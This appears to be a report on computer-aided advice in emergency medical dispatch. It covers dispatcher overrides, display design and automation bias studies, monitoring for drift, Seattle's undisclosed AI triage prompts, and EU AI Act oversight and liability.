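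An evaluation of overrides has to compare the software's choice of vehicle with the dispatcher's for the same event. Comparing events where dispatchers overrode the software with events where they didn't would make overrides look harmful even if they helped, because overrides are more common in complex events, which tend to have worse outcomes whoever chooses the vehicle. Randomly hiding the recommendation, as in the Swedish trial, would be even more reliable. In that trial, overrides made the choice of patient less accurate, but the trial judged accuracy by patients' vital signs, which would not show whether a road was blocked or a crew was tired.

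### Overriding the protocol in London

Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) studied a related kind of override, in which call-takers raised the priority that a scripted protocol recommended. They analysed outcome data from a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service, which used the Medical Priority Dispatch System. The study covered three priority levels, from lowest to highest Charlie, Delta and Echo.

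If call-takers could hear danger that the script missed, the patients whose priority they raised should have been sicker than those they left at the original level. The researchers compared how often crews in each group found a cardiac arrest and how often they "blued in" the patient, meaning they drove to hospital with lights and sirens. An odds ratio above 1 would mean that the outcome was more common among patients whose priority a call-taker had raised.

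| Override | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie to Delta | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| Charlie to Delta | Blued in | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| Delta to Echo | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |
| Delta to Echo | Blued in | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the results contradict the belief that call-takers can accurately tell when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates.

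The figures are far too imprecise to support that conclusion. No patient with a raised priority was in cardiac arrest, which gives an odds ratio of 0, but the interval also allows for odds 41 times as high as those of other patients. Even the most precise result is compatible with call-takers picking out patients who had more than twice the usual odds of an emergency drive to hospital. The study found no evidence that overrides helped, but it did not rule out that they did. It covers only decisions to raise a priority, so it cannot show how well call-takers judge when to lower one.

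The study also has a conflict of interest. Clawson was affiliated with the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch. Four of the study's five authors, including Clawson, later signed a letter from that organisation defending the protocol against a study of over-triage. In the letter, *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), they called themselves "the stewards" of the protocol. The conflict doesn't make the London numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want a larger, independent study before telling call-takers not to rely on what they hear.

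### When a second ambulance is worth sending

When two ambulances have similar forecast travel times, a dispatcher can send both. This protects the patient if one gets stuck in traffic, but leaves one fewer ambulance for other calls. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* proposes a system called IDEAL, which would recommend sending a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest only when it might arrive much earlier than the first.

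A simulated emergency on Hong Kong Island one evening in January 2025 illustrates the problem. Google forecast a journey of 712 seconds from the Morrison Hill depot and 802 from Mount Davis, so a dispatcher would have chosen Morrison Hill. But as traffic changed in the simulation, the journey from Morrison Hill took 932 seconds and the one from Mount Davis took 792. Google's optimistic and pessimistic estimates would not have helped, because the ranges for the two depots overlapped almost completely.

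IDEAL takes the first ambulance's route as given and works in three steps:

1. It builds a set of plausible traffic conditions from the time, the weather and past ambulance journeys. The set is larger when past forecasts in similar conditions were too optimistic.
2. For each set of conditions, it calculates how much sooner an ambulance on the fastest alternative route would arrive. It keeps the largest of these gains.
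3. It recommends a second ambulance if that gain exceeds a threshold, which the service sets higher when ambulances are scarce.

Suppose there are only three plausible conditions. If traffic is clear, the first ambulance arrives sooner. If a road that both ambulances use is blocked, both are delayed and the first still arrives sooner. If there is a jam near Morrison Hill, the second arrives 140 seconds sooner. The most time a second ambulance could save is therefore 140 seconds, so IDEAL would recommend sending one if the threshold were 120 seconds but not if it were 180. A second ambulance adds no protection if it gets stuck in the same jam as the first, so it matters a great deal which roads slow down together.

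The rule depends on the best plausible gain and ignores how likely that gain is. A jam with a 5% chance counts as much as one with a 50% chance if both are in the set. This suits a service that mainly wants to avoid disasters, but the rule will often mean sending a second ambulance that turns out to be unnecessary.

The researchers tested IDEAL by replaying 1,160 incidents with live traffic estimates from Google. The table shows how much longer the first ambulance to arrive took than the fastest simulated route.

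| Policy | Extra ambulances | Average delay | Average delay in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ambulance, by Google's forecast | None | 5.2 s | 79.8 s |
| IDEAL, selective | 25% | 3.7 s | 61.6 s |
| IDEAL, selective | 50% | 2.5 s | 43.3 s |
| One from each depot every time | 100% | 3.4 s | 60.9 s |
| IDEAL, second ambulance every time | 100% | 1.0 s | 20.5 s |

Sending 50% more ambulances cut the average delay by under three seconds. About two-thirds of the benefit went to the 5% of patients with the longest delays, whose average delay fell by about 37 seconds. If survival from cardiac arrest falls by 10% a minute, this reduction would improve those patients' chances of survival by about 6% in relative terms.

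The extra work for the fleet could also be small, because the rule applies only to suspected cardiac arrests. These made up roughly 0.9% of calls in Copenhagen, so sending a second ambulance to half of them would add less than 0.5% to the number of dispatches. But Copenhagen already sends two vehicles to each suspected arrest, and a service like that would gain only from choosing better where the second vehicle starts.

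The comparison also favours IDEAL somewhat, because the fastest simulated route was the best of three, including one that IDEAL had suggested and the other policies could never use. The travel times came from Google, not from ambulances using sirens, and the replay did not measure whether other patients waited longer because a second ambulance was away.

No dispatchers have tested IDEAL. Hong Kong's fire service supplied the records and a senior ambulance officer advised on procedures, but in the replay the computer carried out every recommendation. A dispatcher might refuse to send a second ambulance when it is the last one in its district, or send one whenever the patient sounds very ill. Either habit would change the system's benefits and drawbacks.

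## Designing how and when advice is shown

The same recommendation can help or hinder a dispatcher depending on when it appears, how it is worded, what reasons come with it and whether it interrupts her. Each of these design choices also takes up seconds or some of her attention. Few researchers have tested them on working dispatchers, so much of the evidence comes from students and online workers.

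### Which step to help with

Nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day reach the Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre in Cwmbran. About 15 of them lead to the dispatch of a critical care team, which brings the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit to the patient. A clinician and an allocator, who work 12-hour shifts at a desk called the critical care hub, have to find those 15. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed the hub for more than 50 hours before any software existed, to find out where it might be useful. They identified three decisions:

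1. **View.** Each call appears as a single line in a list. Staff decide whether to click on it and read the call-taker's notes, which they do for over half of all calls.
2. **Interrogate.** They decide whether to get information directly from the scene, usually by listening to the live call or contacting a crew. Fewer than 2% of calls get this far.
3. **Dispatch.** They decide whether to send a team, which happens for fewer than 1% of calls.

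Staff wanted help with the first decision but strongly opposed help with the last. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and up to 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Staff also communicate with each other or with somebody outside the hub every two minutes on average. When both staff members are busy with teams in the field, nobody may look at the list for half an hour, while about 40 new calls arrive. A score beside each call could show staff which of the 40 to open first.

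Dispatch decisions depend on a lot of information that the software would not have. Staff mostly remember or write on paper what skills the crew at the scene has, which hospital is short of beds today and which team has faulty equipment. Clinicians also interpret sounds. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask whether that baby is the patient.

Limited time makes an algorithm's reasons hard to check. One clinician pointed out that a colleague who is asked to justify a judgement gives a very short answer that is easy to challenge. Staff expected software to give long answers and misunderstand their questions. They would want to see which facts it had used and where it had found them, but they dreaded software that scrolled their screen to point these out. They were describing an imagined tool, and a current language model might well answer briefly. But a clinician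 would still have to compare its answer with the call while the patient waited.

Opening a call unnecessarily also does less harm than dispatching a team unnecessarily, because it takes only a click and a few seconds, while the dispatch may leave the next patient without a team. Missing a patient is equally serious at every step, though, and a score could make this more likely. Staff now open over half of all calls. If they came to open only those with high scores, they would never see the notes that might show a low score to be wrong. Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone trapped under a heavy object whose call is coded by the call-taker as a minor fall. A score based on the same line could easily repeat that error.

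The hub has already tried one unobtrusive marker, a flag that call-takers could add to calls that might interest the critical care team. They flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones. The flags gave hub staff more work without any benefit they could see, and the service removed the function. The planned replacement is a simple score within the existing list. Wilson and colleagues chose this form partly because clinicians could give quick feedback on a sample of scores each shift. There are no results from live use yet.

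Other prototypes are at a similar stage. In *Designing a Human-in-the-Loop AI System for Incident Consolidation and Severity-Aware Triage*, Dursunoğlu, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) describe software for disasters, when many people report the same incident. It groups duplicate reports, estimates their severity and puts them on a map. They have tested it on synthetic calls but not yet with users. In *DispatchMAS* (2025), an AI agent plays the dispatcher in a conversation with a simulated caller. Four physicians rated its advice in 100 such calls, but no dispatcher took part.

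### Instructions and descriptions

People respond very differently to the advice "send the police" than to the warning "risk of violence", even when both come from the same calculation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to call either medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

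One group of participants received no advice. The other four each received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model, given as either an instruction or a flag. The biased model suggested involving the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants did not know that the advice might be biased.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men differently by race or religion. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for Caucasian men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion was not mentioned. For non-experts, the odds were 55% and 72% higher. With biased flags, neither group's decisions differed significantly by race or religion.

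The next table shows how strongly people followed the advice. An odds ratio of 1 means that a suggestion to call the police had no effect on the decision.

| Form of advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an instruction from the biased model would raise this to about 55%, while a flag would leave it nearly unchanged, at about 27%. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam explains that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves.

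But the flags did less harm mainly because people gave them less weight. People also gave less weight to flags from the unbiased model, and non-experts hardly responded to those at all. A centre that replaces instructions with descriptions may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice as well as reducing the harm of bad advice. The experiment also changed two things at once, because when the model did not recommend the police, the instruction groups saw an explicit recommendation for medical help, while the flag groups saw nothing.

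The participants were hospital staff and members of the public, not dispatchers, and Adam and colleagues do not describe any time limit. Their result is a good reason to avoid instructions where a model may be biased and operators can judge the case themselves, but a weaker one where the software is usually better than the operator.

Recommendations helped in an experiment closer to choosing an ambulance. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with up to a minute per choice. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89% and cut the time per choice from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. Students with recommendations also did better than the software itself, which was right on only 82.5% of missions. They were slightly worse at noticing errors in the software's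 calculations when it also made a recommendation (93% against 94%). Unlike an operator listening to a frightened caller, the students had every relevant fact on the screen.

### Explanations that take seconds to check

An explanation should let an operator compare the software's reasons with what she already knows. If the software recommends unit 12 because it is nine minutes away, an operator who knows that a bridge on its route is closed can see the mistake at once.

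In the vehicle experiment, some students saw bar charts of how each vehicle scored on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Others saw the same charts with symbols showing how the software had adjusted each score for conditions such as traffic. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds without charts, 19.9 with the plain charts and 15.7 with the symbols. Students were faster with the symbols than with the plain charts, probably because they could see at a glance what the software had taken into account. Designers therefore can't assume that the shortest explanation is the quickest to use.

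The charts improved accuracy only when students also had a recommendation. This comparison is tentative, because the overall test did not show that the charts' effect depended on recommendations. Still, it suggests that giving operators more information without a recommendation will not necessarily improve their decisions.

Showing reasons only on request would save space on a crowded screen. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let students choose on each mission whether to see a fuller explanation. The students opened it 41% of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Always showing the fuller explanation saved time but didn't improve accuracy in that study. When the researchers pooled the results of their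 experiments using this task, they found that explanations also improved accuracy.

Explanations can also make people check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants given fuller explanations decided faster and verified the advice less often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some earlier studies found that explanations didn't help, or that they made decisions less accurate because people became more inclined to agree with the advice.

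Explanations also helped under Tatasciore and Loft's 12-second limit. None of these experiments involved dispatchers, and their explanations were unusually easy to check because students could compare each chart with a map on the same screen. A dispatcher can't check the calculation behind the Swedish risk score in 12 seconds, but she could check a line such as "breathless when speaking, nurse's note 19:42".

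### Making people think first

People often accept an explanation without examining it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

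| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. People without AI were right on nearly half of the meals where the AI was wrong, so none of the designs came close to undoing the harm from wrong advice.

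Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors, so a dispatch centre shouldn't choose a design based only on what operators prefer.

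Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure in the alien-medicine puzzles. Answering before they saw the advice made people under the timer less likely to accept bad advice, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 and scored almost the same.

Dispatch centres should not delay a cardiac arrest alert to make the call-taker think. A 14-second delay would reduce the patient's chance of survival by roughly 2% in relative terms, and a 30-second delay would reduce it by about 5%. A 14-second delay matters little to a patient who has already waited half an hour.

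A centre could also add the extra step only where it helps most. In an exploratory analysis, people who often accepted bad advice scored 70% on hard puzzles if they answered first and 55% if they saw the advice first. The others did about equally well either way and were quicker with the advice first. But these were lay people solving logic puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues cite a warning that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer, which would be a real drawback with software as useful as the Swedish tool.

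Reminders to be careful take less effort than requiring operators to answer before they see the advice, but they seem to help less. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software prompted participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. These prompts did not make their decisions more accurate, but fuller explanations did. Skitka's "Verify" labels did not help either. Such reminders don't specify what to look for, and people may stop reading them after a few repetitions.

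### When to interrupt

An interruptive alert covers part of the screen or makes a sound, and the operator has to deal with it before continuing. She will almost certainly notice it, but every false alarm distracts her. A quiet marker, such as a number or a coloured dot in a list, takes only a glance to read but is easy to miss.

How an alert is shown should depend on how fast the patient could get worse and how often the alert is right. Suppose an operator needs five seconds to read and dismiss an alert. The Copenhagen system's alerts were right 17.8% of the time, so operators would spend about 28 seconds on alerts for each cardiac arrest correctly flagged, which is clearly worthwhile. The Norwegian stroke system's alerts would be right an estimated 3% of the time in ordinary use, so operators would spend nearly three minutes for each stroke correctly flagged and be interrupted on a fifth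 of all calls. That system would need a higher alert threshold, or a quiet marker that the operator sees as she finishes her questions.

In the Welsh hub, interrupting staff for the highest-scoring 5% of calls would mean about four interruptions an hour, in addition to some 30 exchanges with other people. Wilson and colleagues concluded that any support there must not interrupt. They based this on observing real dispatch work under pressure, but did not compare kinds of alert. The Copenhagen trial compared a visible alert with no alert among working call-takers, so it can't show whether a more forceful alert would have done better.

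An alert that interrupts the operator should probably lead straight to an action she has practised. *From 911 to Hospital* describes a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and memory of the case got worse. By analogy, "Ask again: is he breathing normally?" may work better than "Suspect cardiac arrest", because the call-taker doesn't have to work out what to do next. Although the first prompt is an instruction, it only directs her to gather evidence, and she still makes the judgement herself.

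### Training with examples of failure

Training with examples of the software's errors could teach operators which cases to check, and it takes no time during a call. Hearing three calls in which the software mistook gasping for normal breathing is more useful than a general warning that software can fail.

In Skitka's study, students taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but no fewer omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which prompting clinicians as they made a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about errors beforehand. This evidence is indirect, because neither finding comes from dispatchers and teaching people about bias is different from having them practise on real failures.

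Practice could also give operators feedback they don't get on the job. In the vehicle experiments, students learned after every mission whether the software and their own choice had been right. A centre could replay 40 past calls with known outcomes, pausing each when the advice appeared, and then reveal the result.

If the software is right 80% of the time, about 8 of the 40 examples should be errors, since a session made up entirely of failures would teach operators to reject good advice. Some of the errors should be missing warnings, because general teaching did not help with those. The first few examples should probably be successes, because earlier work found that early mistakes make people distrust a system. Swaroop and colleagues made their AI give the best answer in its first two recommendations for this reason. The instructor should then count how often trainees accept wrong advice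 and how often they reject right advice.

### A screen for one decision

Suppose an ambulance has just become free at a dispatch centre like Uppsala's. Two patients at level 2A are waiting: an 84-year-old woman who is weak and has stopped eating, and a 79-year-old man with a fever and back pain. The table shows a possible screen for choosing between them, with rough estimates of the time each feature would take.

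| What the screen does | Basis | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows no advice until the dispatcher selects the patients and presses a button | **Evidence** from the Swedish trial for the tool as a whole; **inference** that the button itself helps | None compared with that tool |
| Lets her click her own first choice before the advice appears | **Inference** from lay people's timed puzzles | 2 seconds |
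| Marks one patient | **Evidence** from the Swedish trial | None |
| Labels the mark "highest predicted risk", not "send first" | **Inference** from the mental health experiment | None |
| Gives one line of reasons, with their source and time | **Inference** from students choosing vehicles, some with a 12-second limit | 5 seconds |
| Leaves out the confidence colour | **Evidence** from the Swedish trial that dispatchers ignored it | None |
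| Offers a short list of reasons if she departs from a high-confidence mark | **Inference** from the overrides in the Swedish trial | 2 seconds |
| Keeps new notes and overdue reassessments visible, whatever the score | **Inference** from experiments on omission errors | A glance |

The dispatcher selects both patients and clicks on the woman. The mark then appears beside the man, with the line "fast breathing and fever, nurse's note 19:42". The dispatcher asks the nurse, who confirms that he was struggling to finish his sentences. The dispatcher then sends him the ambulance. The woman's row still shows when her next reassessment is due, so the absence of a mark doesn't look like an all-clear.

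If the nurse had instead said that the woman was now in severe pain, the dispatcher could have kept her first choice and tapped "pain" in the list of reasons. The list should appear only for high-confidence marks, because overriding those caused most of the loss of accuracy in the Swedish trial. This design uses the software's confidence estimate without requiring dispatchers to interpret a colour. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that showing people the software's confidence did not make their decisions more accurate.

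All this would add about 10 seconds, a small part of the time that the Swedish tool's advice saved. The mild label and the first click are the riskiest choices, because they could make dispatchers less willing to follow a tool that was right more often than dispatchers were when the two disagreed. A centre should test both against the plain mark before adopting them. It should not show the panel for a priority 1 call, because the nearest ambulance has to leave at once.

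## Monitoring deployed systems and assigning responsibility

A dispatch centre that starts showing its staff computer-generated advice still has to find out whether the advice helps its own patients. From the first day, it needs to record what is on an operator's screen when she makes a decision, because nobody can reconstruct that a year later.

### What to record

| What the centre records | What goes wrong without it |
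|---|---|
| The forecast or recommendation, the alert threshold and the software version | Nobody can link a change in results to an update |
| When the advice appeared | Advice that came after the decision may seem to have caused it |
| The operator's decision, when she made it and, if possible, her first choice | Following the advice looks the same as agreeing with it |
| Any override and the reason for it | Knowing about a blocked road looks the same as distrust |
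| The response time, the treatment and what happened to the patient | A patient whom the advice saved looks like a false alarm |
| The same details for calls without an alert | Missed emergencies never come up for review |

Even the basic question of whether a system could have caused a harm depends on knowing when it was in use. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links that city's software to a wrongful-death lawsuit. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes such a lawsuit, over the death of a woman who waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance. But she waited in 2022, and dispatchers first saw the software's live prompts in December 2023.

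### Why agreement rates are not enough

A centre can easily count how often its operators follow the software, but it can't detect automation bias from that figure. Suppose two centres each log 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right | 855 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Followed when wrong | 45 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |

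Centre B's dispatchers follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they catch few of the software's mistakes. Centre A's catch more than half.

Even the second row overstates the effect of the advice, because dispatchers would have made some of the same mistakes without it. If they would choose the same wrong option in 40 of every 100 such cases without seeing the advice, then the advice accounts for about 5 of the errors at centre A and 50 at centre B. To measure that baseline, a centre has to observe decisions that dispatchers make without seeing the advice.

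### Silent running and random hiding

A centre can first run the software and store its advice without showing it to anyone. This shows how accurate the software is on local calls, how many alerts it would raise per shift and whether they would come early enough to be useful, but not how operators would respond.

Silent tests for rare emergencies can take a long time. A centre needs roughly 200 cases to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points. Copenhagen's software processed that many cardiac arrests about every three months, but a centre a tenth of the size would need more than two years.

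After deployment, the software can hide its advice in a random share of cases, as in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials. Comparing those cases with the rest can show whether the advice changes the results.

Hiding advice is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the advice helps. Patients whose dispatchers don't see it get the care they would have had without the software, and wrong advice can harm patients too. Hiding advice becomes harder to defend as evidence of benefit builds up, so a centre should decide in advance what result would end the test and ask an independent committee to watch for it. The centre could also show all the most certain alerts and randomise only the doubtful ones, but it would then not learn how much the most certain alerts help.

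A centre that hides advice for very few patients can deprive them of useful advice without learning whether it helps. The Swedish trial hid its advice in nearly half of 1,245 situations, which gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Hiding it in only a tenth would have raised the margin to about 9 points, larger than the benefit the trial found. A small centre would do better to run a short test with equal groups or pool its results with other centres.

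Callers in an emergency can't give meaningful consent to how these systems are used. *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel* (Waitzman and Abramowitz, 2026) recommends informing the public about AI in emergency care, and telling patients or their families about its use afterwards if there is no time during the emergency. A centre could do the same for hidden advice.

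### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance as conditions become less like those in its training data. Waitzman and Abramowitz give the examples of an ageing population, migration and new triage protocols. They also warn that a vendor's update may change a risk threshold without clinicians knowing, so the log needs to record the software version. The Swedish researchers retrained their model in two planned updates during the trial, so a single accuracy figure for the whole period would combine results from three versions.

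The share of alerts that are correct can fall without the model getting worse. If cardiac arrests became half as common among Copenhagen's calls and the model's error rates stayed the same, the share of its alerts that were correct would fall from 17.8% to about 10%. A centre should therefore track sensitivity and specificity as well.

An overall figure can also hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose 5% of cardiac arrest calls come from speakers of one minority language, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 85% to 45%. Overall sensitivity falls by only two points, to 83%, which a centre could easily dismiss as chance.

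### When a success looks like a false alarm

Advice can also change the records that a centre uses to judge it. Suppose a 71-year-old woman calls because she is short of breath. The software estimates a 40% risk that she will become seriously ill if she has to wait, so the dispatcher sends an ambulance at once. The crew gives her oxygen, she recovers, and she goes home the next day. Her record now shows a high score and no serious illness, the same as the record of someone who was given a high score but was never in danger.

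Now suppose 100 patients like her call, the 40% estimate is exactly right, and a fast response reduces the risk to 10%.

| | Become seriously ill | Appear to be false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 wait | 40 | 60 |
| All 100 get a fast response | 10 | 90 |

Thirty of the 90 apparent false alarms are patients who would have become seriously ill without the fast response. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, it will estimate a 10% risk for patients like those it flagged. This is below the alert threshold of 20%, so the new version will not flag them. If they then get a slower response, 40 in every 100 will become seriously ill, and the vendor will be able to correct the estimate only from their records.

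The centre could measure the benefit by hiding the advice on randomly chosen calls. Suppose dispatchers who don't see the advice still send a fast response to half of these patients, but choose them no better than chance. Of every 100 patients, 25 would then become seriously ill, compared with 10 when the advice is visible. The centre would see that the alerts prevent 15 serious illnesses per 100 patients, even though 90% of the alerts look like false alarms.

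Retraining is harder to fix. The vendor can include response time in the training data and have the model predict what would happen after a long wait, but few high-risk patients will have waited long. Those who did may have sounded healthier in ways that nobody wrote down, so the model could still underestimate the risk. Predicting what the crew finds on arrival, as the Swedish tool mostly does, avoids the effect of treatment but not of arriving sooner.

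### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

When Seattle dispatchers follow their software's advice, a patient can be left out of the city's records. Beekman reported in the *Seattle Times* in June 2026 that the fire department had used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling callers. The software comes from Corti, which also developed Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. When it classifies a call as suitable, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The city's ambulance contractor runs the line, and the ambulances its nurses order are exempt from the city's time limits.

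The department confirmed the practice two months after the newspaper started asking, and described its approach as conservative. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and that the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. Corti had advertised the work, and The Urbanist had named Corti in an article about the city's AI pilots, but few callers would have known. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), the 2019 memo that warned of bias had also advised the department to plan to share details with the public.

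According to the department, the prompts increased calls sent to the nurse line by 32%, though Corti had announced 50%. Neither figure shows how often dispatchers follow a prompt or how many of the extra callers needed an ambulance. The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line more consistently, but they did not. When Beekman asked, the department had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes.

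The missing outcomes are a particular problem because they come from calls where dispatchers transferred the patient. If a dispatcher wrongly ignores a prompt to transfer, a city crew may find a minor complaint and record it, but if she wrongly follows one, the patient may wait for hours without the city knowing. The city's data could therefore make the prompts look safer than they are, and a model retrained on it might recommend even more transfers.

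City councillors questioned the department in September. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that fire chief Harold Scoggins described the transferred calls as "now out of our system" and left tracking them to the contractor. The contractor would have to agree to change this, and it had signed a new five-year contract the year before. A centre should therefore secure access to outcome data before signing such a contract. Officials also said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program.

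### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no national law comparable to the EU's AI Act for dispatch software, so local rules matter a great deal. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects patients' information but doesn't require a centre to show that its software gives good advice. A Seattle ordinance requires a review of surveillance technologies. The criteria listed in the city's *Q4 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* include collecting identifiable data and raising reasonable concerns about racial equity or social justice. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) describes the city's review of the fire department's computer-aided dispatch system under these rules, but the city has not assessed the AI prompts.

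The city has been more careful with another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), published before or early in a six-month pilot, explains that crews tell patients about the software and that patients can refuse it. Crews check the transcript and then the summary before anything enters the medical record. An opt-out would be harder to offer during a 911 call, but the city could publish an assessment of the prompts.

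The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. RAYVN, a software vendor, points out that the classification depends on how a system is used, not how it is marketed. It is less clear whether a tool that only forecasts journey times qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on this high-risk category.

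*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for these systems until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the centres using it must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design stays the same. The amendment also lets centres process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This could help them find failures that affect only some callers.

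The Act's human oversight article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use and disregard or override its output. The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

Teaching operators about automation bias is a modest safeguard, since it did not reduce omission errors among the students in Skitka's study. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In dispatch, the context includes workload, which the centre, not the provider, controls.

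### Who is responsible for wrong advice

A dispatcher makes the final decision, but she can't be held responsible for a threshold she didn't set or an update nobody told her about. This limit still applies when people are involved "end to end", which is what a councillor wanted after the Seattle hearing. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes the remark. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter criticises the belief that having a person review an algorithm's decisions removes the need to worry about the algorithm.

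The law may not settle who is responsible either. Israel's national ambulance service uses AI in triage and dispatch, and Waitzman and Abramowitz report that clinicians there remain legally responsible for their decisions. However, no binding Israeli standard divides responsibility between clinicians, institutions and vendors. It is unclear whether a paramedic who follows harmful advice is solely liable, or who is accountable if the paramedic overrides the advice and the patient gets worse. Waitzman and Abramowitz think this uncertainty could lead some clinicians to follow AI to protect themselves from blame and others to avoid it out of fear.

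A simple calculation shows how unequal blame could encourage deference. Suppose an operator disagrees with the software and believes that her own choice has a probability *p* of being right. Let *O* be the blame she expects for a wrong override and *F* the blame for following wrong advice. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override when (1 − *p*)*O* is less than *pF*, which is the same as:

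*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If a dispatcher is blamed equally for wrongly overriding the computer's recommendation and for following a wrong one, she overrides whenever she thinks she is probably right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she needs to be more than 75% sure to override. At 70%, she would send the recommended ambulance even though she believes it is probably the wrong one. If the centre instead blames her more for following wrong advice, she will reject advice that she thinks is probably right.

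The size of this effect in dispatch is uncertain, because real operators also care about their patients and experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Seattle does not penalise dispatchers who ignore prompts, which removes one pressure to follow them. But a centre can create the same pressure without a formal penalty, for example by asking for a written reason only when an operator overrides the software, or by investigating only the overrides that end badly.

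Waitzman and Abramowitz propose legal protection for clinicians who act in good faith, contracts that make vendors share liability, and a continuing duty on institutions to validate and audit their systems. In a dispatch centre, investigators could use the log to see what the operator knew and how long she had to act. If the notes contradicted the advice and she had time to read them, her decision deserves scrutiny. If nothing on the screen contradicted the advice, investigators should look first at the model, the threshold and the centre's decision to use them. To assign blame fairly, the centre should review random samples of followed and overridden advice in the same way, including cases that turned out well.
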